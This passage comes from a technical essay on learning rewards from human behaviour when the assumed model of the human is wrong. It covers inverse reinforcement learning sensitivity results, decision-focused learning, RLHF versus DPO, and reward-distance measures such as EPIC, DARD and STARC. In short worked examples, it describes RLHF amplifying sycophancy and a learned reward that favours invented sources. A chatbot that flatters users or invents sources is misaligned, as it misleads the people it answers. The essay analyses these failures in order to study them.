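Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. Even a modest assumption of this kind can rule out a lot. For example, if we assume that people pull the better lever more than half the time, they must want A.

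Other kinds of data can help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She would reason differently in each case, so a researcher who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right. Her choices when she knows Bob's hand would also help, if the researcher assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

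*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends recording behavior on tasks whose reward the researcher already knows. The learner can use these examples to fit a model of how people choose, or to learn to predict reward directly from behavior. If someone steers to the left of a target the researcher has marked, the error must come from their steering rather than their preferences. The method still assumes that people make similar errors when the researcher doesn't know what they want.

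### How far a small error can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how a slightly wrong model of the human affects the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between real and assumed behavior, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They did not measure regret, because the reward may be used in an unspecified environment, and in some environments small reward errors cause large losses.

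Their first result is discouraging. In their example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ), which is highest at a = θ. The learner assumes softmax choice, sees a single action very close to 1, and infers that θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, this person is about a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny band around that action than the softmax rule implies. A learner who knew this would infer that θ is near 0.

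If the band is 10⁻¹² wide, the person's choices fall in it only about 0.06% of the time, and the KL divergence between the person and the model is about 0.01. Hong and colleagues prove that for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of records, a person can diverge from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared parameter error more than half the largest possible. But the person's quirk has to fall exactly where the records are, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In the example, almost all further choices would fall outside the band, and the learner would soon infer that θ is low.

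Their second result gives conditions under which the error stays in proportion:

average squared parameter error ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

Here the divergence is computed at the true reward and averaged over the states the person visits. c measures how sharply the log probability of each action curves downward as the parameters change. c must be above zero everywhere, and exactly one reward must fit the data best.

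With unlimited records, the proof is short. The learner picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable under its model. Because of the curvature, the average log probability is lower at the true parameters by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. This drop can't exceed the KL divergence, because no model can give the choices a higher average log probability than the process that produced them does. Rearranging gives the bound.

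The curvature condition can fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which "up" is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is p(1−p), where p is the chance of picking the first answer. As the gap grows from 0 to 5, the multiplier 2/c grows from 8 to about 300, so the guarantee is weakest when people choose most consistently.

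When a person has false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the size of the error in those beliefs times 2|A|R/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. Their grid experiments use five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, which makes the multiplier 100,000. An error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs then gives a bound of 1,000, which rules out almost nothing.

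The experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In three grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stop worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. Some underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. In a moon-landing game, where the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished training. In all tests, the parameter error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

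Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players mishandled gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, then moved the learner's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot towards this imitation. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. Some improvement was inevitable, since the last model had generated the data. More usefully, no small error in the model caused a sudden large error in the reward, at least with one parameter to infer.

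### Biases that reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect rationality. For each, they altered one part of the calculation a perfectly rational person would make. For example, the simulated person might plan only a few steps ahead or exaggerate the chance of good outcomes. They used 20 random decision problems with 64 equally likely rewards, and scored the learner by how much probability it gave to the true reward.

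When the learner knew the bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at some strength, make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Behavior is informative if it varies with the reward, as with the bus manager's occasional errors. In one grid, a rational person walks around a hole to a large prize whether a smaller prize nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A shortsighted person goes to the smaller prize only if it is worth something, so the learner can infer its value from the path.

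A learner that wrongly assumed softmax choice could do worse than if it had ignored the data, giving the true reward a probability below the initial 1/64. But a rough model of the bias was often good enough. A learner that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength usually did better than one that assumed softmax choice, and so did one that confused two kinds of shortsightedness.

Chan and colleagues measured both parameters and outcomes in a driving simulation where a car merges between two others. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned. The parameter measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if the learned weights are in the right proportions. The outcome measure, return, is 1 for the best trajectory and 0 for driving straight on at a constant speed, so regret on that scale is 1 minus the return.

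| Steps the driver planned ahead | Cosine similarity | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 | 0.144 |

The most accurate weights led to three times as much regret as the second most accurate, and weights that barely resembled the true ones still earned 86% of the best return. These figures come from a single task, and the fitting procedure started from the true weights, an advantage it wouldn't normally have. The planner also found only locally good trajectories, which may explain some of the regret when the weights were nearly perfect.

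### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what people were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

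Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four grids and gave the learner a wrong list of the demonstrator's options. They measured how the learner's confidence about the reward parameters changed. They also measured regret, which they defined as the true reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list. Regret can be negative because a wrong list sometimes helps by luck.

| The learner's mistake | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
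|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds imaginary options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row. The mistakes changed the learner's parameter estimates, but usually not enough to change its behavior. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In such cases the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The learner's list left out the even worse routes and added better ones, so the person seemed to have picked the worst route available, and the learner inferred that they liked long routes through lava.

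When it is unclear which options a person considered, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many rather than too few, because a long list is likely to include something worse than the person's choice. This is less of a problem for chatbot comparisons, where the team knows which two answers it showed, but not whether the rater read both to the end.

### When the discount factor or the dynamics are slightly wrong

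Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They use a STARC distance, which tracks worst-case regret, instead of squared distance. This distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that, for the usual models of choice, any error in the learner's discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

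Potential shaping causes this. Suppose a person can go straight to an exit, which is worth 1, or pass through a side room, which is worth 0 overall. The person's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. A reward that gives 182 for entering the side room and −200 for leaving it fits the person's choices under the learner's assumption, because the side room is then worth 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0. With the correct discount factor, it is worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2. An agent that plans with this reward and the correct factor therefore goes through the side room, and its normalized regret is 1.

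Mistakes about the dynamics can do the same. Suppose a person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, drift up or drift down. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight step to the right and 2 for a drifting one, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite values for steps to the left. The person behaves identically under both rewards, but on a dry floor, going right is better under the first and going left is better under the second. A learner that wrongly assumes the person believes the floor is dry will infer the same thing in either case, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

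These theorems don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward fits best and so exclude these alternatives. The side-room example needs rewards about 200 times larger than what is at stake, and a formula with a few sensible parameters may not allow rewards that large. That restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too.

Assuming a badly wrong discount factor for the human can be harmless. Suppose a learner is given the price the bus company pays for an engine but assumes that the manager ignores the future, when the manager's true discount factor is 0.9. The learner then overestimates the cost of running an engine, new or old, by 1.45. If it plans with a discount factor of 0.9, it still keeps every new engine and replaces every old one, so its regret is zero.

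Skalse and Abate also find that a wrong softmax temperature, which sets how noisy people's choices are, doesn't change the ranking of policies because it only multiplies the reward by a constant. This holds only if the same temperature applies to all the data. If raters are careful with short answers and careless with long ones, fitting a single temperature will underestimate the differences in reward between long answers.

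### Recent evidence from people and chatbot feedback

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots. The researchers trained five reward models for each person and a separate agent on each model, then judged the agents by their performance, which is closer to regret than to parameter error. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's official reward, which simulated raters did not do. The researchers take this as a sign that people have preferences the official reward leaves out. People may also have rated inconsistently, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

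Measuring people's biases first has a similar difficulty. Psychologists have found that people learn more from good news than from bad, and more from evidence that confirms their choices. These findings come from fitting a standard learning model to people's choices between two uncertain options. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) applied the same model to a simulated agent that used Bayesian inference and had neither bias, and the results still showed both.

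For chatbots, the Bradley–Terry model requires each answer to have a single score that explains every comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can go in a circle, because different qualities matter in different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a constructed example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94%, and c to b 64%.

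Suppose answers a and b flatter the user and the other two don't. If we weight each answer by how often the chatbot gives it, the log odds in comparisons between the two groups favor flattery by about 0.32 on average. But even with unlimited data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, weighted the same way, are about 0.07 lower for the flattering answers, which reverses the raters' preference.

Raters also differ in their tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mixture of tastes behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would show the difference, since B never comes first. Rawat adds that a single fitted reward implicitly weighs some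 people's preferences against others', and that DPO has the same problem.

One option is to let the temperature vary. Some methods lower the weight of every comparison in situations where people tend to err. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts the people who avoided the error, and adjusts the temperature for each response instead. The adjustment requires an assumption about which responses are biased, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior can't supply this kind of assumption.

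The recent work weakens the case for treating chatbot ratings as one person's softmax choices, though it doesn't overturn the earlier results. A team can extend the earlier test for ambiguous rewards by fitting the same records with several plausible models of the human, such as one who is shortsighted and one who chooses from fewer options. If the models recommend different actions, the team will probably learn more from a few tasks with a known reward than from another thousand ordinary comparisons.

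## Choose whether to fit the reward or the decision

If every available model of people is somewhat wrong, a team has to choose which errors to accept. The usual procedure, estimate-then-optimize, finds the parameters that best explain the records and then makes the best decision under them. Decision-focused learning instead looks for the parameters that would have led to the decisions with the best outcomes, even if those parameters predict badly. Unlike the two sides in the debate over structural and reduced-form methods, both procedures fit a model, but they use different criteria for a good fit.

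### A loss that counts only bad decisions

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a loss for the second procedure. Let c be the list of true costs and ĉ the predicted costs. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) writes the loss as

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − z*(c)

Here w*(ĉ) is the decision with the lowest predicted cost, and z*(c) is the lowest cost any decision could have achieved. The formula gives the regret of a single decision, written with costs instead of rewards.

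Suppose a route planner chooses each morning between a bridge and a free road. Traffic has four equally common levels, from 0 to 3. The bridge is 2 minutes slower at levels 0, 1 and 2, and 10 minutes faster at level 3. The planner must predict the bridge's time saving as a linear function of the traffic level x.

| Traffic level | True saving in minutes | Least-squares line, −4.4 + 3.6x | Another line, −10 + 4x |
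|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4.4 | −10 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.8 | −6 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.8 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.4 | 2 |

The least-squares line has a mean squared error of 10.8, the lowest of any line. But a driver who follows it takes the bridge at level 2, which wastes half a minute a day on average. A driver who follows the other line always takes the faster road, even though that line has a mean squared error of 36.

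The loss depends only on whether each prediction is above or below zero. A small change to the line usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a smoother substitute, called SPO+. In this example, SPO+ is zero when the predicted saving has the right sign and is at least half the true saving, and it rises linearly as the prediction falls short of that. In their experiments with shortest paths and investment portfolios, the approach helped most when the prediction model was misspecified.

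### When each procedure has lower regret

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows how the comparison depends on whether the model is right. In one of its test problems, a shop must order stock before it knows the demand, and a missing item costs five times as much as an unsold one.

In a simple example, a kiosk loses $1 on each unsold newspaper and $5 on each customer it turns away. Daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The best order is 397 papers, which is enough on five days out of six.

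Suppose the kiosk's model wrongly fixes the standard deviation of demand at 500, leaving only the mean to learn. With unlimited records, estimate-then-optimize learns the correct mean of 300. It then orders 784 papers, because the model overstates how much demand varies, and the average cost is $484 a day instead of the $150 that the best order would cost. Decision-focused learning settles on an impossible mean of −87, but this leads to the best order, 397 papers, which has no regret.

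The ranking reverses if the model has the right standard deviation. Estimate-then-optimize uses every day's demand to estimate the mean. Decision-focused learning picks the order that would have been cheapest over the records, which is roughly the level that demand exceeded on one day in six. Few days fall near that level, so its answer is noisier. After n days, the expected regret is about $75/n a day for estimate-then-optimize and $167/n a day for decision-focused learning.

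Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this for a broad class of smooth problems. If the model is right and the sample is large, estimate-then-optimize is no more likely than fitting the decision directly to exceed any given amount of regret. This is because regret near the best decision is roughly proportional to the squared parameter error, and maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the records most probable, has the smallest such error in large samples.

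If the model is wrong, some regret can remain however much data there is. With more data, decision-focused learning approaches the best decision the model can produce, while estimate-then-optimize approaches the decision implied by the best-fitting parameters, which is never better and often worse. In simulations with 10 to 50 records, the ranking of the two methods reversed gradually as the assumed standard deviations moved away from the true ones.

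With 50 days of records from the kiosk, estimate-then-optimize has lower regret as long as the assumed standard deviation is within about 16 of the true 100. With 5,000 days, the assumed value has to be within about 1.6. More data therefore favors decision-focused learning unless the model is exactly right, because data reduces noise but not misspecification. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove general results along these lines in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*. They split regret into a constant part, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n. Decision-focused learning is never worse on the first two, but estimate-then-optimize can do better on the third when the model is nearly right.

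These results don't transfer directly to reward learning. The kiosk owner can calculate from yesterday's demand what any order would have cost, but a learner that sees a commuter take the free road can't calculate how much true reward the bridge would have given. To compute the loss, the learner needs tasks with a known reward or a model of how people choose, and that model may be the part that is wrong.

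### Regret can shrink faster than parameter error

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a small example in which regret falls much faster than parameter error. A planner sees a number x, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and chooses z between −1 and 1 at an average cost of x·z. The best choice is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The model predicts a cost of (x − θ)·z, and the true θ is 0.

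If the planner estimates θ as 0.2, it chooses wrongly only when x is between 0 and 0.2. A mistake costs 2x, which is at most 0.4 there. Averaging over all x gives

regret = θ²/2 = 0.02

Small parameter errors cause little regret because they change a decision only when the options are nearly tied, and the wrong choice then loses little reward. With n records, the typical error in θ shrinks like 1/√n but regret shrinks like 1/n. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the parameter error to a tenth and the regret to a hundredth.

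Decision-focused learning improved more slowly with more data in this example. In simulations with up to 2,048 records, its regret shrank roughly like n^(−2/3), so a hundred times as much data would reduce it to about 1/22 of its size. The method can't distinguish two values of θ that lie between the same two neighboring observations of x, because both lead to the same decisions on the records. Least squares also uses the sizes of the costs.

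The general result depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the chance that the best option leads the next best by less than δ is at most proportional to δ^α. If the model is right, regret shrinks at these rates, leaving out logarithms:

| Procedure | General rate | Near-ties of any frequency (α = 0) | The example (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimize | n^(−(1+α)/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1) |
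| Decision-focused learning | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) |

The faster rate for estimate-then-optimize requires predictions to be accurate in almost every situation, not just on average. Learned reward A, from the example with a thousand answers, fails this requirement because it has one large error.

Hu and colleagues also compared estimate-then-optimize with SPO+, a decision-focused method, on routes across a five-by-five grid where travel costs depended on five features in a complicated way. Estimate-then-optimize did better when the fitted formula could represent the true costs. SPO+ did better with a linear formula that couldn't, but its routes could still be poor. With a flexible method, estimate-then-optimize did almost as well as with the correct formula and again beat SPO+. They point out that SPO+ is guaranteed to find the best decisions only if the model is right, and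 in that case they expect estimate-then-optimize to do better anyway.

This suggests trying a more flexible model before changing the loss. A planner that estimated a separate saving for each traffic level would have neither prediction errors nor regret in the bridge example. For a learned reward, though, flexibility helps only with errors in the reward formula. If raters favor flattery and the learner treats their choices as reflecting the true reward, a more flexible reward model will learn that bias more precisely.

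### A reward that is accurate on the recorded comparisons

A reward can also fit the comparisons well and lead to a bad policy because the comparisons are lopsided. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood to n comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let E be the root mean squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the recorded pairs. Under their conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

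E ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

where C depends on the range of the rewards but not on n. With enough data, the learned reward is therefore accurate for the mix of pairs in the records. But the best policy under it can remain poor however large n is.

Their proof uses four answers and two features that affect them. For example, the first feature could be an invented source, with a true weight of −1, and the second a friendly tone, with a true weight of 0.1.

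| Answer | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, invented source | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| Plain, invented source | −1 | n |
| Plain, no invented source | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly, no invented source | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between the two answers with invented sources, so only the remaining one provides evidence about invented sources. In that comparison, a rater sees the two plain answers, one with an invented source and one without, and has a 27% chance of preferring the one with the invented source. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives invented sources the largest positive weight it can, and the highest-scoring answer has an invented source. That answer's regret is at least 1, so expected regret is at least 0.27 for any n.

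The mistake barely affects accuracy on the recorded pairs. With 10,000 comparisons and the limits that Zhu and colleagues place on the weights, the learned weight on an invented source is about 1.4 instead of −1. This adds about 0.0006 to the mean squared error, because only one pair in 10,000 depends on that weight.

### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues keep the fitted reward but change how the system uses it. Their pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest advantage over a reference under any set of weights reasonably consistent with the records, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

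The reference here is the plain answer without an invented source. The friendly version is better than the reference by the weight on friendliness, which is estimated from nearly 10,000 comparisons at about 0.1, with a lowest plausible value of around 0.06. An answer with an invented source could plausibly be worse than the reference by more than 1, because the weight on invented sources is estimated from a single comparison and is very uncertain. The system therefore chooses the friendly answer without an invented source, which is the best of the four.

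The guarantee multiplies the bound on E by a coverage coefficient K:

regret ≤ C′·K·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

K is large when the records give little information about the difference between the best policy and the reference. In the example, K is about 1 for the best answer, but it would be about √n for either answer with an invented source, which would cancel the benefit of more data. The records need to cover only the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

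Nobody compared the best answer with anything. Its coverage is good only because the model is built on the assumption that friendliness is worth the same with and without an invented source. If that assumption is wrong, K can look reassuring when it shouldn't.

The choice of reference also matters, and one that the team knows to be acceptable is safer than one that is merely common. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the features that appear most often in the data. In their example this would fail, because the most common answer is the plain one with an invented source. Adding a friendly tone to that answer is a safe improvement, while removing the invented source looks risky after a single comparison. The pessimistic system would therefore always choose the friendly answer with an invented source, for a regret of 1.

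Their exact method is hard to apply to large neural networks. They argue that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect, because it keeps the chatbot near answers that the data cover. This penalty would also share the weakness above if the starting model often invented sources.

### Fitting a reward model or using DPO

DPO fits predictions by Elmachtoub and Grigas's standard, although it can look like decision-focused learning because it skips the separate reward model. It finds the policy whose implied rewards make the recorded choices most probable, and never measures how good the policy's answers are.

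DPO and the two-stage method give the same policy when unlimited comparisons connect all the answers, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there are no limits on what either model can represent. They can differ when one of the models is too simple.

Suppose a chatbot can give a short answer worth 0, a medium one worth 1, or a long one worth −3. It starts by giving each equally often, for an average reward of −0.67. Raters compare the short and medium answers 99% of the time and the short and long answers 1% of the time. The number of comparisons is unlimited, and the penalty weight λ is 1. A simple reward model can only add a fixed amount for each step up in length, and a simple policy can only multiply an answer's probability by a fixed factor for each step. The table gives the average true reward after training.

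| Which model is too simple | Reward model, then optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reward model only | −1.67 | 0.68 |
| Policy only | −0.09 | −1.67 |
| Both | −1.67 | −1.67 |

In most comparisons, the medium answer beats the short one, so a reward model that can fit only a trend scores longer answers higher. The chatbot then gives the long answer 64% of the time and does worse than before training. DPO avoids this problem when only the reward model is too simple, because it doesn't use one. When only the policy is too simple, the two-stage method does better than DPO. Its reward model gives the long answer a very low score, so the optimizer moves the policy towards short answers, which is the best this policy can do.

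The sizes of these gaps come from a constructed case, but a team should still check whether its reward model or its policy can represent preferences that the other can't. The two-stage method is more attractive if the reward model can, and DPO is more attractive if the policy can. In practice, neither model may be clearly simpler, because engineers often build the reward model by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model, as Liu and colleagues note. Both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, so neither fixes a wrong model of the raters.

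The two-stage method also produces a reward model, which the team can use to score new answers or train a different chatbot. DPO's implied rewards depend on the starting model and omit a constant that can differ for each prompt.

### Using the fit for another decision

A model fitted to one decision may work poorly for the next. Suppose the bridge starts charging a toll, which the driver considers as bad as some number of extra minutes on the road. The planner subtracts those minutes from the predicted saving. The table gives the average minutes lost per day with the two earlier lines and with −13 + 6x, which has zero SPO+ loss when there is no toll.

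| Toll, in minutes | Least squares | −10 + 4x | −13 + 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without a toll, the line −10 + 4x was perfect because its predicted savings had the right sign. The fit did not require their sizes to be right, so a 3-minute toll is enough to make it the worst of the three lines. SPO+ requires the predicted saving to be at least half the true saving, which protects the third line against the 3-minute toll but not the 6-minute one.

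The kiosk example has the same problem. If turning a customer away cost only $1, the best order would be 300 papers. The model with the correct mean gives that number despite its wrong standard deviation, while the decision-focused model gives −87. Hu and colleagues count this as an advantage of separate predictions, which people can use to explore what would happen under different constraints.

Least squares isn't safe at every toll either, but it is sensible when a team doesn't know which toll to expect. If the true saving is s and the prediction is ŝ, the planner makes a mistake only when the toll t lies between them, and its regret is then |s − t|. Adding up this regret over all possible tolls gives (s − ŝ)²/2. Squared error is therefore a decision-focused loss for a planner that treats every toll as equally likely.

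## Compare the learned reward with a known true reward

Calculating a planner's squared error requires knowing the true savings. In a simulation, researchers know them because they wrote the true reward function, so they can compare a learned reward with it directly.

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's return under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out two weaknesses of this test. If the policy does badly, the researcher can't tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. A good result applies only to the environment tested. In the example with a thousand answers, learned reward B led to the best answer, but would have led to the worst one if a rule had blocked the best.

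Training policies also takes a lot of compute. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids it for that reason and instead scores how well the learned and true rewards agree in ranking a large set of trajectories. The paper considers it an advantage that this score covers all trajectories, not just the top-ranked ones. This helps for some uses, but learned reward A ordered 99.8% of pairs correctly and still ranked the worst answer first.

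Outside simulations, a team rarely knows the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the learned reward with a stand-in fitted to a very large set of human data. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. The team can't measure the second distance without the true reward, so it has to argue that this distance is small.

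### Why plain distance fails

Straight-line distance is a poor guide to regret because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the bus manager's four true rewards by 100 moves them a distance of 555 but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the company recorded its costs in units a thousand times larger, the true rewards would be only 0.011 away from their negatives, which rank all policies in the opposite order.

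### A limit on every error

For a single choice, regret is at most twice the largest error in any score. A similar limit holds for repeated choices, but the errors can add up over time. Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every possible transition. On any step, a policy's expected reward then differs by at most ε between the two, so its return differs by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

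Let Ĵ be the return under the learned reward, π̂ the policy that maximises it, and π* the truly best policy. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1−γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1−γ)

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward. Regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9 and 200ε when γ = 0.99. The proof doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, so the bound still holds if they change, provided the limit ε also covers any transitions that become possible.

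A small average error gives no such guarantee, because the agent chooses which transitions to repeat. Suppose a learned reward is exact in 999 of 1,000 states and too high by 1 in the last, where the agent can stay indefinitely. The average error is only 0.001, but the agent may stay in that state and lose almost 1 on every step, for a discounted total of nearly 100 if γ = 0.99.

The limit on the largest error has the opposite weakness, since it can be large when nothing is wrong. Adding 5 to every reward makes ε equal to 5 without changing any decision. Better measures remove such harmless differences before comparing the rewards.

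### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, was the first to do this without training a policy. It has two steps.

The first step removes potential shaping. It replaces the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. If someone raises the potential of s by 1, R(s,a,s′) falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and since the formula subtracts that average, the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant.

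The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1−ρ)/2)

This distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

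16·K·‖R‖·(EPIC distance)/(1−γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which an optimal policy, for either reward, makes some transition likelier than it is in the coverage distribution. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K could be as high as 4,096, so the distance may have to be tiny before the bound excludes anything.

The Mirage reward was designed to show what happens when coverage is poor. An agent has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal.

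| Reward | EPIC distance, random actions | EPIC distance, random and expert actions | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

An agent acting at random rarely reaches the spot, so by that measure Mirage is the most accurate of the three imperfect rewards, though it leads to by far the worst policy. Adding expert actions to the mix gets the agent around the wall often enough to reveal the problem. Unlike the researchers, however, a team with a real learned reward would not know where to look.

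The distances did predict performance for the other rewards, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. In that maze, the two accurate rewards led to returns of −6.3 and −5.0, while two rewards from an inverse reinforcement learning method, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to −22.7 and −29.0.

### DARD

EPIC's random pairs of states include many that could never follow one another. A home robot's reward model has no training data in which the robot jumps across the room in an instant, so its score for such a jump is close to arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that score in its comparison.

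Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the dynamics. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, changes the first step to

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The second step is the same as EPIC's. A few impossible transitions remain in the last term, because S″ follows s′ and may not be able to follow S′, but they are usually close to possible ones.

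In a test with a simulated robot arm, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned from reward labels (0.182). But the policy trained on the preference-based reward had a return of 32.8, while the policy trained on the label-based reward had a return of 82.3, about the same as with the true reward. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. That gap is small for such a large difference in return, so even here DARD is better for ranking rewards than for predicting how much return will be lost by training on them.

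DARD assumes the dynamics will be about the same in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as when a robot moves a few millimetres at a time towards a target. After the adjustment, most of what is left is then noise in the learned reward.

### STARC on the bus example

Skalse and colleagues proposed Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, a family of distances that also depend on the dynamics. It is based on the theorem, as Skalse and Abate state it, that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and how each action's reward is divided among its possible next states. For example, the two rewards for replacement engines that were sometimes duds differed in the last way.

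A STARC distance removes all three differences:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by shaping or by a different division among next states.
2. Divide by the size of the result, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy π, work out its value V in each state, and use

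c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Skalse and colleagues call it value-adjusted levelling (VAL).

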